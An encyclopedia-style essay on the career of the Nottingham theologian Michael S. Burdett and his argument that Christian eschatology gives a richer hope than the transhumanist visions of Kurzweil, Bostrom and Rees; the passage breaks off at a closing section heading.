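# Michael S. Burdett: career and thought of a theologian of technology

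## From engineering in California to a theology doctorate at Oxford

Michael S. Burdett (born 1981) is a theologian from California and Associate Professor of Christian Theology at the University of Nottingham. He writes mostly about technology and the hopes people place in it, many of which he traces to religious sources. Before becoming an academic, he worked in aerospace and robotics, and he has since advised the Church of England's Ethical Investment Advisory Group on AI and Big Tech, according to the University of Oxford's short biography *Michael Burdett*.

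On his University of Nottingham staff page, Burdett lists his specialities as eschatology and theological anthropology. Eschatology is the part of Christian theology about the future that Christians believe God will bring. It covers the last things, traditionally death, judgement, heaven and hell, as well as the resurrection of the dead and the Kingdom of God. Theological anthropology is the Christian account of what a human being is. It includes the claim, from the first chapter of Genesis, that humans bear the image of God. Theologians have long disagreed about what that image is. Some locate it in reason, others in the capacity for relationship or in the task of caring for the rest of creation.

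Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits, including ageing and death. Its adherents look forward to the posthuman, a being so changed by technology that it no longer counts as human in the present sense. In *Eschatology and the Technological Future* (2015), Burdett explains that he prefers "transhumanism" to "posthumanism" because it makes plain that the movement relates to humanity by transcending it. Kyle Hubbard, reviewing *Transhumanism and Transcendence*, a collection of essays to which Burdett contributed, put its following at a few thousand people. Hubbard also quoted the movement's own statement that it relies on "rational thinking and empiricism" and not on divine intervention. Theologians take an interest in this small movement because transhumanists hope for things that Christians also hope for, such as the defeat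 of death, but expect to get them by other means.

Burdett's work also belongs to science and religion, the academic field that studies how scientific and religious claims bear on each other. A research centre in the field, the Ian Ramsey Centre at Oxford, and a learned society, the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR), publish profiles of him. Much of the available information about his early career comes from such profiles.

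### Degrees and industrial work

The fullest list of his degrees is in the Ian Ramsey Centre's *Michael Burdett*:

| Year | Degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | BA, Theology | Azusa Pacific University |
| 2007 | BA, Math/Physics | Azusa Pacific University |
| 2007 | BS, Civil Engineering (Structural and Hydrology) | California State University, Fullerton |
| 2009 | MPhil, Theology (Modern Doctrine) | Regent's Park College, Oxford |
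| 2013 (2012 in Oxford's archive) | DPhil, Theology | Regent's Park College, Oxford |

Azusa Pacific is an evangelical Christian university east of Los Angeles, and Fullerton is a campus of the state system in neighbouring Orange County. Oxford calls its PhD a DPhil.

According to the same profile, Burdett worked in aerospace and robotics "for several years" with a firm that had contracts with NASA and with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, which builds and operates robotic spacecraft for NASA. Nobody has reported that he worked for NASA itself. Almost the same sentence appears in other biographies, including ISSR's *Dr Michael Burdett* and the Marginalia Review of Books' *Michael S. Burdett*, a contributor's note from before his 2015 book came out. These notes probably all go back to one text, so the repetition adds little evidence. None of them names the firm, dates the work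 or describes what he did there. His engineering degree gives little indication of his role, because it covered structures and water, which are some way from robotics. The Ian Ramsey Centre adds that he has received academic and professional awards in engineering, physics and theology, but doesn't name any.

Burdett took his first degree, in theology, at twenty-two or twenty-three, three years before he qualified in engineering. These dates do not fit very well with the usual short account of his life, in which an engineer turns to theology. The Houston Centre's *Michael Burdett* gives the plainest version of that account, saying that he went to Oxford for graduate work in theology and philosophy "after a career" in the aerospace and robotics industries in California.

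The dates also make it hard to see his work in industry as a separate stage between his education in California and his move to England. SCIO (Scholarship and Christianity in Oxford, a study and research centre at Wycliffe Hall) lists him on its staff from 2008, and the Oxford MPhil he completed in 2009 is ordinarily a two-year course, so he probably arrived in the autumn of 2007. That leaves three years, or at most four, between the theology degree and Oxford, during which he finished two further degrees at two different universities. His several years in industry must fall within the same period or extend back into his first spell as an undergraduate. Either way, he was working and studying at the same time for at least part of it. This is an inference from completion dates, which a dated CV could refine.

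Burdett's own account, on the Nottingham page, is more careful than the Houston Centre's, which otherwise follows it almost clause by clause. He writes that he "gave up working in" the two industries to pursue "further graduate work in theology and philosophy" at Oxford, and he does not mention a career. "Gave up" does suggest that he chose to leave a job he could have kept, but he already had a degree in the subject he left it to study.

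Neither the Nottingham page nor Burdett's other biographies say why he left engineering, and no interview in which he explains the decision has come to light. He may have discussed it in one of his recorded talks, which include *The Search for Meaning Amidst Cosmic Annihilation, Transhumanism and the Last Judgement* (Burdett, 2018), a seminar for the Faraday Institute in Cambridge. The closest he comes to an explanation in print is a remark that SCIO published when his 2015 book appeared. He said the research behind the book came from "a personal desire to bring together my two vocations as an engineer and theologian". This explains his choice of topic but not his change of profession, though "two vocations" suggests that he doesn't think of himself as having exchanged one for the other.

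It is unclear whether Burdett has a separate undergraduate degree in philosophy. He writes on his Nottingham page that he has "undergraduate degrees in physics, philosophy, engineering and theology". The Ian Ramsey Centre lists three bachelor's degrees, none with philosophy in the title, and ISSR, the Marginalia Review of Books and the University of Oxford mention only engineering, physics and theology. ISSR's list of his qualifications also gives one BA from Azusa Pacific, where the Ian Ramsey Centre gives two. Burdett recalls starting out at "several universities in the Los Angeles area", but the listed degrees come from only two. He may have studied philosophy as part of another degree or at a university missing from the lists, but no published source confirms either.

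### George Pattison and the study of technology at Oxford

Burdett writes that he studied at Oxford under George Pattison, an Anglican priest and philosophical theologian who was born in 1950 and is now retired. Pattison was Oxford's Lady Margaret Professor of Divinity from 2004 to 2013, throughout Burdett's graduate study. Pattison wrote his doctorate on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, and in 2000 he published a book on the later work of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger's writing on technology has influenced theologians more than that of almost any other modern thinker.

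Heidegger held that the essence of technology lies in a way of seeing rather than in machines. Seen this way, everything shows up as a resource that people can order and store, so a river becomes a supply of hydroelectric power and a forest becomes timber. His term for this is usually translated as "enframing". He thought theology was open to a similar complaint, because theologians who make God the highest item in a system of explanation also turn God into something at their disposal.

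Pattison (2005), in *Thinking About God in an Age of Technology*, accepted the force of this complaint and looked for a way of thinking about God that would escape it. He developed the idea in discussions of bioethics, the place of theology in the university, the arts, and life in the modern city. One chapter deals with earlier theologies of technology and another with Heidegger's essay on the subject. The theologian John Macquarrie, who had held the same Oxford chair and co-translated Heidegger's *Being and Time*, called the book "timely and sobering" in a review for the *Church Times* and noted that Pattison does not claim to say where such thinking will finally lead.

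Much Christian writing on technology is ethics, and asks whether a given device or treatment is permissible. Pattison had treated technology as a question about how people think at all, and therefore about how they can think of God. For a student with an engineering background, this was an unusual approach to find in a professor of divinity. Burdett takes a similar approach in the introduction to his 2015 book, where he sets ethical questions about new technologies largely to one side and states his interest in technology as "a universalising and totalising force on society and humanity". His thesis also draws on Heidegger at length, and he was still lecturing on Heidegger in 2019, together with the French critic of technology Jacques Ellul, according to Patheos' *Michael Burdett at the St John’s Timeline Project* (2019).

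It is harder to say how much of this he owes to Pattison. On the Nottingham page, Burdett describes his training as philosophical theology with a leaning towards continental philosophy of religion, which closely matches the tradition of Kierkegaard and Heidegger in which Pattison worked. But he says only that he studied under Pattison, whereas he says another theologian, John Webster, "formed" him considerably at a later post in St Andrews. One large part of his subject also does not seem to have come from Pattison's book *Thinking About God in an Age of Technology*, since none of its chapter titles mention the future, eschatology or transhumanism. Burdett told SCIO that when he surveyed the literature he found very little that brought Christian eschatology together with the present-day preoccupation with a technological future, and he set out to fill that gap.

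### The 2011 chapter on Bacon, Fedorov and Teilhard

The first public sign of Burdett's doctoral project was a chapter he published before finishing the degree. It appeared in *Transhumanism and Transcendence* (2011), a collection of essays by Christian theologians on human enhancement, the use of technology to improve bodies and minds beyond ordinary health. Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, edited the book, and Georgetown University Press published it in September 2011. Burdett's chapter, "Contextualizing a Christian Perspective on Transcendence and Human Enhancement", directly follows the editor's introduction and is the earliest item on the Ian Ramsey Centre's list of his publications. Announcing the volume that November, Cole-Turner wrote in *New Book on “Transhumanism and Transcendence”* (2011) that some contributors had been finishing doctorates on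 transhumanism while the book was in preparation, and that Burdett "drew upon his studies at Oxford" for his chapter.

The chapter is about three men whom Burdett draws together in a passage quoted by Bardziński (2015) in *Between Bioconservatism and transhumanism*. Francis Bacon (1561–1626), an English statesman and philosopher of science, expected his new science to lessen the effects of the Fall, humanity's lapse from its original condition, and to extend human dominion over the world. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox thinker who worked for most of his life as a librarian, regarded death as the ultimate enemy and thought that Christians should work to overcome it by raising the dead through technology. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, favoured the technological enhancement of humanity because he believed that each step in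 evolution leads towards what he called the cosmic Christ.

Burdett concluded from these cases that there is "a tradition within Christian history" that has no particular problem with enhancing humanity through technology. He argued that Christians considering enhancement today should therefore remember that outright rejection is only one of the positions their predecessors have taken.

Reviewers disagreed about whether he had shown this. Bardziński thought he had, and went further than the quoted passage, crediting Burdett with proving that the three men can be seen as a historical Christian foundation for modern transhumanism. Hubbard praised the exposition as insightful but counted the essay among the weakest in the book, though he admitted that this judgement might reflect his own biases. He thought Burdett had tried to build a tradition out of three unconnected "theological outliers".

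Hubbard has a point about the word "tradition". In a tradition, later figures read earlier ones or at least draw on a common stock of ideas, and setting three summaries side by side does not show that. The more modest claim, that Christians have not always been hostile to technological enhancement, survives his objection. Three serious counterexamples are enough to establish it, and it helps that they come from different centuries and churches. But three outliers cannot show that openness to enhancement was ever common, or that it was good theology. A Christian critic of transhumanism could accept everything Burdett reports about Bacon, Fedorov and Teilhard and reply that all three were mistaken.

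Burdett published a further chapter on Teilhard in 2012, and all three men reappear in his 2015 book, where he complains that writers on Christianity and transhumanism have failed to set the movement in its long history. By then he was much more critical of the movement than Hubbard's description of him as one of the contributors most open to it suggests. The change is already visible in his doctoral thesis, *The God of possibility and promise* (2012), which argues that Christian eschatology offers a stronger account of the future than transhumanism does.

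Oxford's online archive dates Burdett's thesis to 2012 and records its deposit on 9 September 2013, while the Ian Ramsey Centre gives 2013 as the year of the doctorate. Universities often confer a degree some time after the candidate has completed the thesis, which may explain the difference, but neither the archive nor the Centre specifies which event its year refers to.

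## Posts at St Andrews, Wycliffe Hall and Nottingham

Burdett writes on his University of Nottingham page that after his doctorate he spent three years as a researcher at the University of St Andrews, in Scotland. He then returned to Oxford for two years in "a permanent research fellowship" and joined Nottingham in 2018. This suggests he was at St Andrews from about 2013 to 2016 and at Oxford from 2016 to 2018.

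A contributor's note in the Marginalia Review of Books describes his position differently, as Postdoctoral Fellow in Religion, Science and Technology at Wycliffe Hall, Oxford, and visiting fellow at St Andrews. The note probably dates from the middle of the period he assigns to St Andrews, since it lists his first book as forthcoming in 2015 and mentions a grant project that began in 2014.

Both accounts can be true. A visiting fellow usually has a main post somewhere else, and a researcher on an Oxford project could have lived and worked in Scotland. Burdett had been on the staff of SCIO, the study centre at Wycliffe Hall, since 2008, and he seems to have kept his ties with Oxford throughout. He also writes on his Nottingham page that he held an Oxford research fellowship "for a number of years", which suggests more than two. The terms of his Oxford post may have changed in 2016, from a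 postdoctoral fellowship (normally for a fixed term) to a permanent post. It is unclear whether St Andrews ever employed him.

John Webster (1955–2016), an English Anglican theologian, took up a chair of divinity at St Andrews in 2013 and died in May 2016. His time there matches Burdett's three years almost exactly, which supports Burdett's chronology. Burdett says that both Webster and his students shaped him.

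Webster had held the Oxford chair before George Pattison, Burdett's teacher. Pattison started from modern culture and asked how anyone could think about God within it, whereas Webster argued that theologians should start from what Christians believe God has revealed about himself and understand everything else, including human beings, in that light. Burdett doesn't say which of Webster's ideas he adopted. He trained in philosophical theology but now calls himself a systematic and constructive theologian, meaning one who works out how Christian doctrines fit together, and Webster would have encouraged that move. The research project Burdett began in 2016 also takes its main terms, creaturehood (being a finite creature of God) and deification (being drawn into God's own life), from doctrine. The timing fits Webster's influence, though both are old topics that Burdett could have come to in other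 ways.

### Wycliffe Hall, SCIO and the grants

Wycliffe Hall is an evangelical Anglican college that trains clergy and also teaches other students. It became a permanent private hall of Oxford University in 1996, according to doc.surf's *Wycliffe Hall Oxford*. These halls are smaller than the ordinary colleges, have Christian foundations, and can enter students for Oxford degrees. Regent's Park, where Burdett did his graduate work, is also a permanent private hall.

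SCIO runs in partnership with the Council for Christian Colleges & Universities (CCCU), an association of mostly North American institutions, and brings their students to Oxford for a period of study. Its founder and director, Stanley Rosenberg, also teaches at Wycliffe Hall, and in *SCIO Summer* he recommends the programme to prospective students as good preparation for graduate work. Burdett was SCIO's director of studies in religion, science and technology, according to a contributors' note on the Portobello Bookshop's website. At Oxford, a director of studies normally arranges the teaching in a subject and often does some of it. Burdett's profiles give his title but don't describe his duties, so the grant projects are the best evidence of what he did at SCIO. Most of the figures below come from SCIO's *Science and Religion*.

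| Project | Years | Funder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuring Adam and Eve | 2012–15 | BioLogos Foundation | $286,000 |
| Bridging the Two Cultures I | 2014–16 | Templeton Religion Trust | about £1.15 million |
| Co-creating Ourselves? | 2016–19 | John Templeton Foundation | £141,000 |
| Bridging the Two Cultures II | 2017–19 | Templeton Religion Trust and Blankemeyer Foundation | about $2 million |
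| Christian Flourishing in a Technological World | not known | Issachar Fund | not known |

The first project was about human origins. BioLogos is an American organisation, founded by the geneticist Francis Collins, that tries to persuade Christians that they can accept evolution. Its grant paid for two international conferences, several articles and a book, *Finding Ourselves After Darwin* (2018), about three doctrines that evolution makes harder to state. If humans descended gradually from other animals, it is difficult to say when they began to bear the image of God, who committed the first sin, or why a good God would make creatures through millions of years of suffering and death. Rosenberg edited the volume with Burdett, Michael Lloyd (the principal of Wycliffe Hall) and Benno van den Toren, a theologian based in the Netherlands. ISSR calls Burdett a co-editor, but the Ian Ramsey Centre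 calls him an "associate editor".

"Bridging the Two Cultures" was much larger, and its purpose was training. The title comes from C. P. Snow's 1959 lecture on the gulf between scientists and literary intellectuals. SCIO brought academics to Oxford to learn to work across that gulf, then supported their teaching and research on science and religion at home. The second round took 25 faculty members from CCCU colleges and other faith-based institutions, some of them in Latin America and Africa. It also mentored student researchers and involved college presidents, provosts and chaplains, presumably because lecturers who return with new ideas about evolution need the support of their college's leaders.

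"Co-creating Ourselves?" was closest to Burdett's own subject. SCIO lists no project of that name, but its "Glorification and Creaturehood in an Age of Biotechnological Enhancement" has the same funder and nearly the same subtitle, and is almost certainly the same grant. The project aimed to bring theology together with neuroscience, psychology and biology, and to apply the results to debates on human enhancement. SCIO describes its main activities as an international symposium, several articles and a monograph. Burdett says this grant and the Issachar grant fund the book on death that he is still writing. A Patheos profile lists him as co-director of a project that may be the Issachar one.

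According to his profile at OCTAI, an Oxford group, Burdett has "helped lead" projects worth more than about £4 million. The sums in the table total roughly £3 million at the exchange rates of the time, so the Issachar grant or others must account for the rest. Most of the known money went on training other academics, and the grant closest to his own research was the smallest in the table.

### His advice to the field in 2017

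In *Assessing the Field of Science and Religion* (2017), an article in *Zygon*, one of the field's main journals, Burdett set out what he thought scholars of science and religion should do next. Many of the field's leading figures had retired or were about to, and he wrote as a member of the generation that would take over. For comparison, he went back to a 1968 essay by Ian Barbour, the American physicist and theologian whose books did much to establish the field.

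Barbour thought that the literal reading of Genesis was no longer a major issue, and that most theologians had stopped using God to fill gaps in scientific explanations. Burdett replies that creationists have since built a museum in Kentucky, and that many people see the "God of the gaps" again in the Intelligent Design movement. He adds that, as a specialist in eschatology, he can vouch for the "short shelf-life" of claims about the future, but he goes on to make some himself.

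His main complaint is that for half a century the field has mostly consisted of Christians discussing physics and biology, with help from historians and philosophers. He wants it to include other religions, and cites Pew Research Center projections that the world's Muslim population will grow by 73% between 2010 and 2050 and its Christian population by 35%. He would also like more theologians involved, because scientists who are believers so often lead the discussion. In Africa and South America, he expects the naturalism of Western science to clash with more animistic and spiritual worldviews.

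He also wants more work with the human sciences. One example is the sociologist Jonathan Hill's research on why some North American Christians reject evolution. As Burdett reports it, Hill found that people's social networks and the ideas that circulate in them explain the rejection, while home schooling, level of education and geography do not. If Hill is right, better arguments about Genesis will change fewer minds than theologians might hope.

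The recommendation closest to Burdett's own work concerns science and technology studies, which examines how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. He calls technology "the big elephant in the room". Scholars often forget that Barbour devoted a whole volume to it. Burdett suggests that technology escapes attention because people stop noticing tools that work well. He gives the example of CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. More than forty countries had banned deliberate changes to the genes that people pass on, yet researchers in China had already used CRISPR on non-viable human embryos. Burdett thinks the debate about safety and ethics has left too little room for discussing what such changes would mean for human nature.

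Lastly, he recommends the humanities, especially literature. He describes science fiction as the "cradle of the scientific imagination" and regrets that academics dismiss it as idle speculation even though it influences what people believe about science and religion.

The diagnosis is plausible, but Burdett offers little systematic evidence for it. He relies on his reading, conversations with colleagues and a 2012 meeting at the British Academy, where he says most speakers agreed that the natural sciences had dominated. He does not count publications, and he admits that he knows the British scene best. The population figures are also a weak argument for including other religions, since a religion's size has little bearing on what its scholars could add. A better reason is that a field supposedly about religion has taken nearly all its material from one religion, but Burdett mentions this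 only briefly, as a matter of "playing fair".

Burdett was already following some of his own advice. He had written on technology since his doctorate, and in 2016 he published a piece on Danny Boyle's stage production of *Frankenstein*. He has done much less on other religions. Nearly all the publications the Ian Ramsey Centre lists for him are about Christianity, and the training programme he was helping to lead recruited from Christian colleges.

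Burdett writes almost nothing about money in the article. He mentions that the John Templeton Foundation is the field's major funder, but does not ask whether this affects what scholars study. The foundation and the Templeton Religion Trust both got their wealth from the investor Sir John Templeton (1912–2008), who wanted to encourage scientific work on spiritual questions. Other writers have argued over the effects of Templeton funding. The science journalist John Horgan accepted a Templeton fellowship and in 2006 published an essay about his misgivings. The biologist Jerry Coyne has criticised scientists for taking the foundation's money because he thinks it blurs the line between science and religion. Defenders reply that Templeton also funds sceptics and leaves researchers free to reach their own conclusions.

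No grant in the table gave Burdett his interest in transhumanism, because he was publishing on it by 2011. But apart from a 2012 chapter on Teilhard, nearly all his work on evolution appeared after BioLogos began funding the project on human origins. BioLogos may well have influenced his choice of subject, though that doesn't mean it influenced his conclusions.

### Nottingham since 2018

Burdett started at Nottingham as Assistant Professor of Christian Theology in 2018, according to IxTheo's library record, *Burdett, Michael S. 1981-*. He is now an associate professor. The date of his promotion does not seem to be public, but it was probably 2019 or later, because the Ian Ramsey Centre's profile still gives the lower rank and lists articles as forthcoming in 2019. On his Nottingham page he describes interests ranging from the image of God to bioethics, in which he says he "dabbles". His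 publications there include a 2023 psychology paper on how people in Britain learn to read emotions across cultures, which he wrote with his fellow theologian Alison Milbank and several other researchers.

He also edits Routledge's science and religion series with Mark Harris, a physicist and Anglican priest. Harris helped to discover spin ice, a magnetic material, in 1997, and turned to theology a little later. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Mark Harris*, he moved to Oxford in 2023 as Andreas Idreos Professor of Science and Religion and director of the Ian Ramsey Centre. Harris's recent projects received money from the Issachar Fund and the John Templeton Foundation, which have also supported Burdett.

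Burdett has kept several connections with Oxford. ISSR, of which he is a fellow, lists him as an associate of the Ian Ramsey Centre. Earlier profiles, from his time as an assistant professor, also list him as a member of Oxford's Faculty of Theology and Religion, but newer ones from ISSR and OCTAI do not, so that membership may have lapsed.

In November 2025 Nottingham suspended his department's degree in theology and religious studies, leaving new students only a joint degree with philosophy and ethics, according to Evangelical Focus' *University of Nottingham cuts Theology and Religion studies degrees* (2025). Times Higher Education's *Nottingham ‘would run out of money’ by 2031 without further cuts* reported that the university later proposed to cut 134 academic posts in the Faculty of Arts, which includes theology. In October 2026 the university confirmed 560 job losses across the institution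 and the closure of its music and modern languages departments. *Nottingham University details course closures and 560 job cuts despite protests* (Cox, 2026) does not list theology among the departments to close, and there is no report that Burdett's post is affected.

### The Church of England's advice on Big Tech

Burdett's best-known outside role is with the Ethical Investment Advisory Group, which advises the bodies that invest the Church of England's money, including the Church Commissioners and the Church's Pensions Board. The group brings together experts in theology, investment and business ethics (Church of England, 2023). The investing bodies use its advice to write their own policies.

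The investors had already faced embarrassment over Big Tech in 2018, when the Archbishop of Canterbury accused Amazon of paying almost no tax and the Church Commissioners had to defend their large holding in the company. They argued that they could do more good as shareholders than by selling. The group later reviewed the Church's technology investments and published its advice in September 2022, together with the investors' new policy. Church Times' *C of E policy commends five benchmarks of moral responsibility* (2022) gives a full account.

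The advice is mainly about companies that collect huge amounts of personal data and use machine learning to predict people's behaviour, usually to sell advertising. The group asks investors to judge them by five principles. Companies should help people flourish as individuals, help them flourish in their relationships, side with those on the margins, care for creation and work for the common good. The group also asks the companies to commit publicly to verifiable transparency, human-centred design, the flourishing of children and other vulnerable people, and a technology industry that serves the common good.

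In response, the investors promised to assess their holdings case by case, press companies as shareholders, and work for better regulation and industry standards, but they did not promise to sell. The Church of England's *Policies* page lists restrictions on direct investment in tobacco, pornography, gambling and several other industries, but none on Big Tech. The group's reasoning helps to explain this. The group sees no basic conflict between ethical conduct and shareholders' long-term interests, and argues that companies that lose the public's trust will eventually lose money. That may often be true, but a company can profit for years from a product that harms its users, and the argument gives an investor little guidance during those years.

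Burdett's part in this is unclear. According to the OCTAI profile, he "has been an advisor" to the group on AI and Big Tech. The profile gives no dates and does not mention the 2022 report, although the subject makes a connection likely. Neither the Church of England's announcement (2022) nor the Church Times' account names him. During the review, a Church spokesman told the Church Times that the group was talking to theologians, people from the technology companies, politicians and asset managers, so Burdett may have been one of many it consulted. The report describes people as relational beings made in the image of God, which is one of his specialities, but almost any Anglican theologian could have written that description.

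## The argument about the future in his thesis and first monograph

Burdett's doctoral thesis, *The God of possibility and promise*, became his first monograph, *Eschatology and the Technological Future*. Routledge published the book online in December 2014 and in print a month later, according to Burdett's page in Nottingham's repository. Transhumanists expect the future to come entirely out of what already exists, and he argues in both works that this leaves them with less to hope for than Christians have.

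In his introduction, Burdett gives a weaker and a stronger version of this conclusion. The weaker version is that Christian eschatology offers "a needed corrective" to transhumanist ideas about the future, and the stronger is that it offers a rival to them, with a "radical hope" that technology cannot support on its own. A reader who does not believe in God might accept only the weaker one.

### Futurum and adventus

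The argument depends on two Latin words for the future, which Burdett takes from the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann (1926–2024) and the American Lutheran Ted Peters. *Futurum* is the future that grows out of present conditions. Next year's phone is an example, because engineers will build it mostly from parts and knowledge they already have. *Adventus* is the future that arrives from beyond the present. The standard Christian example is the resurrection of the dead, which no process in a dead body could bring about.

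Burdett writes that *Zukunft*, the ordinary German word for the future, comes from *adventus*, but it is a native German compound meaning "a coming towards", which Germans long used to translate the Latin word. The slip doesn't affect his point that a language can represent the future as something on its way.

He places the two ideas at opposite ends of a scale. Technological futurism, his name for mostly secular visions of a future created by technology, is at one end, and religious accounts are at the other. Peters connects the two ideas more closely in Patheos' *H+ 2* (2022), where he writes that God's adventus releases people at every moment from "the deterministic grip of past causes". In his view, human inventiveness already depends on adventus, so an engineer who relies on futurum alone has misunderstood where new ideas come from.

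The first part of the book traces how Western hopes moved along this scale. It starts with Bacon and Fedorov, whom Burdett had written about in 2011, and continues with American technological utopias of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, whose authors left more of the work to human beings. In a chapter on science fiction, Burdett sorts the stories by whether technology brings adventure, brings oppression, or blurs the line between people and machines. He also asks believers to consider how far such stories have shaped their own hopes.

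### The transhumanist case, and whether Martin Rees belongs to it

The history leads up to three men whom Burdett calls contemporary transhumanists: the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British cosmologist Martin Rees.

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) starts from the desire to get round the limits on human life, which he considers as old as the species. He takes prehistoric burials as a sign of how much the deaths of others disturbed people. He adds that after Darwin it became more plausible to see present-day humans as an early phase of evolution than as its endpoint. His moral argument is about suffering. In a fable he also published in 2005, a dragon that stands for ageing eats thousands of people every day, while respected men explain that this is natural and even good for them. Bostrom asks why a treatment for ageing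 would insult human nature when nobody thinks a vaccine does.

Kurzweil argues that technological progress accelerates because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2045 machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition, an event he calls the Singularity. He doesn't think people will lose their humanity in it, because he regards going beyond limits as the most human thing they do. He is also willing to use religious language. When asked at the end of the documentary *Transcendent Man* whether God exists, he answers, "Well I would say, not yet", a remark quoted in *Super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012). According to *The Singularity*, an article in the journal *Cosmos and History*, he revises the usual idea of God so that posthuman beings could come to have powers like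 those believers attribute to God.

According to Matthew Eppinette's review of the book in the evangelical journal *Themelios*, Burdett thinks all three treat the future as the overriding question, believe biology and technology can remake human beings, and see the future as wholly a product of the past. Burdett also finds that transhumanists share the themes of salvation, transcendence, transformation and hope with religion.

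These parallels are real, but they don't prove that transhumanists borrowed their hopes from religion. Bostrom's history suggests another explanation, in which religion and technology are both responses to an older fear of death. Even if Burdett is right about the borrowing, an idea with a religious past may still be true or useful in a secular form.

Rees fits the group badly. He is best known on this subject for *Our Final Century* (2003), where he gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving to 2100 without a serious setback, and he later helped found a Cambridge centre that studies such risks. He does expect posthumans, and in *On the Future* (2018) he wished space pioneers luck in redesigning their descendants for other planets, but he wanted regulators to restrain such changes on Earth. He also recalled telling Californian enthusiasts for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in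 the hope of reviving them, that he would rather end up in an English churchyard than in one of their refrigerators. They called him a "deathist". According to the Dublin Review of Books, transhumanists dismiss the view that life needs an end to have meaning as "deathist ideology".

Burdett elsewhere quotes Bostrom's two-part definition of transhumanism. In the first sense, it is the view that radical enhancement is both possible and desirable. In the second, it is the study of the potential benefits and dangers of enhancement technologies. Rees fits the second sense but only partly fits the first. "Technological futurist" would describe him better, since Burdett uses that term to cover dystopias as well as utopias. Classing Rees as a transhumanist matters little for the argument about futurum, because he does forecast from present causes. It matters more for the religious parallels, because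 Kurzweil looks to technology for salvation, while Rees often writes about how to survive it.

### Teilhard, Ellul and Heidegger

Burdett then turns to two Christians who had already faced the question. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness, and that technology continues this process by linking human minds across the planet. He expected the process to converge on what he called the Omega Point. An essay on the Oxford Martin School website calls this an obvious precursor of Kurzweil's Singularity, except that for Teilhard it was how the biblical resurrection would happen, with Christ guiding evolution towards it.

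Burdett values Teilhard because of that exception. Teilhard insisted that Omega had to exist already, outside the series and not merely as its last product, or it could not draw anything towards itself. Eppinette reports that Burdett therefore finds a balance in Teilhard, with human work building the future from below while Christ pulls the cosmos forward. The weakness of the scheme is that it treats evolution's convergence as certain, so wars and failed inventions look like delays and are hard to take seriously as threats.

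Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and lay theologian of the Reformed church, had no such confidence. He wrote about *technique*, meaning all the methods that people adopt because they are efficient, in offices and advertising as well as in machinery. He argued that technique perpetuates itself. A new method causes problems, experts answer them with further methods, and at each step the efficient choice seems to be the only sensible one. No government or movement can correct the system from outside, because it would have to use efficient methods to succeed. Only God can break in from outside, so Burdett places Ellul's hope entirely in adventus.

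Ellul's account explains well why reforms of technology so often produce more technology. It also leaves people very little to do, although Ellul said that recognising the system was the beginning of freedom. His book on the biblical city complicates Burdett's label too. In it, God turns the city, a human invention that began in rebellion, into the New Jerusalem, so something of the human past reaches the end. Burdett concludes that the optimist and the pessimist agree that a technological future without God is dangerous.

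Burdett moves from theology to ontology, the study of what it is for anything to be, when he turns to Martin Heidegger. Aristotle had taught that actuality comes before possibility. An acorn can become an oak only because an actual oak produced it, and the kind of thing it is already settles its possibilities. Heidegger reversed the order in *Being and Time* with the sentence "higher than actuality stands possibility", which *Rethinking the Medieval Legacy for Contemporary Theology* quotes. He was thinking chiefly of human beings, whose possibilities are part of what they are. People understand who they are now through what they might become and through the knowledge that they will die. In this sense, the future already shapes the present, though it can't be reduced to present facts.

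If Heidegger is right, forecasters like Kurzweil have misjudged what a human future is, even if their graphs are accurate. But Heidegger was describing how people live towards the future, and a transhumanist can accept that description while still holding that physical causes produce every event. Burdett therefore also needs to show that possibility is something God gives to the world, as well as a feature of human life.

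### Possibility and promise

Burdett takes that step in the book's eighth chapter, with help from Richard Kearney, Eberhard Jüngel and Moltmann.

Kearney, an Irish philosopher born in 1954, argues in *The God Who May Be* (2001) that God is better understood as possibility than as the highest actual being. He reads the name God gives to Moses at the burning bush as a promise about what God will be for people, one they must help to fulfil. Kearney's view allows Burdett to speak of God without treating God as one more item in the present order of things, which Heidegger accused theologians of doing. One drawback is that if God's future depends on how people respond, they may also prevent it.

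Jüngel (1934–2021), a German Lutheran, reached the priority of possibility from the doctrine of justification, the teaching that God accepts sinners through grace, not for anything they have done. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building. Luther disagreed, holding that sinners have nothing in them from which righteousness could grow, so God has to create it, much as God raises the dead. Jüngel extended this to the whole world. He held that God "makes the possible to be possible", a phrase that *Rethinking the Medieval Legacy for Contemporary Theology* also quotes. The actual world therefore does not limit what may happen. This is the strongest statement of adventus in Burdett's argument, and the part that depends most on belief in God.

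Possibility alone offers little comfort, because terrible things are possible too. Burdett takes the idea of promise from Moltmann. In *Theology of Hope* (1964), Moltmann wrote that people know the God of the Bible through promises, many of which contradict their recipients' circumstances. Christianity Today's *The Theology of Hope* (1968), an early account for American readers, explains that Moltmann saw Christ's resurrection as the anticipation of God's kingdom but not yet its arrival. In this view, Christians should meanwhile work in "productive obedience" without supposing that their work will build the kingdom.

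Burdett's own contribution is to ask how each kind of future affects the people who hope for it. In *The God of possibility and promise* he argues that promise protects human virtues because it makes relations between persons ultimate, whereas transhumanists treat self-transcendence as ultimate. Unlike a forecast, a promise creates an obligation to another person. It needs someone who makes it and someone who trusts it, and it gives both of them reasons to be faithful and patient. It also assumes that they will still be there for each other when the time comes. A person whose highest aim is to surpass the present self needs other people only so far as they help with that aim, and may eventually leave them behind.

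Transhumanists can fairly reply that their movement's official aims are not purely private, since Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* counts the design of organisations, economies and political systems among the technologies that could improve human life. Kurzweil has also kept boxes of his dead father's papers in the hope of one day recreating him, which hardly suggests a loss of interest in other people. Burdett's argument works better as a claim about what transhumanism gives its followers reason to value than as a description of how they behave.

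### Novelty, finitude and belief in God

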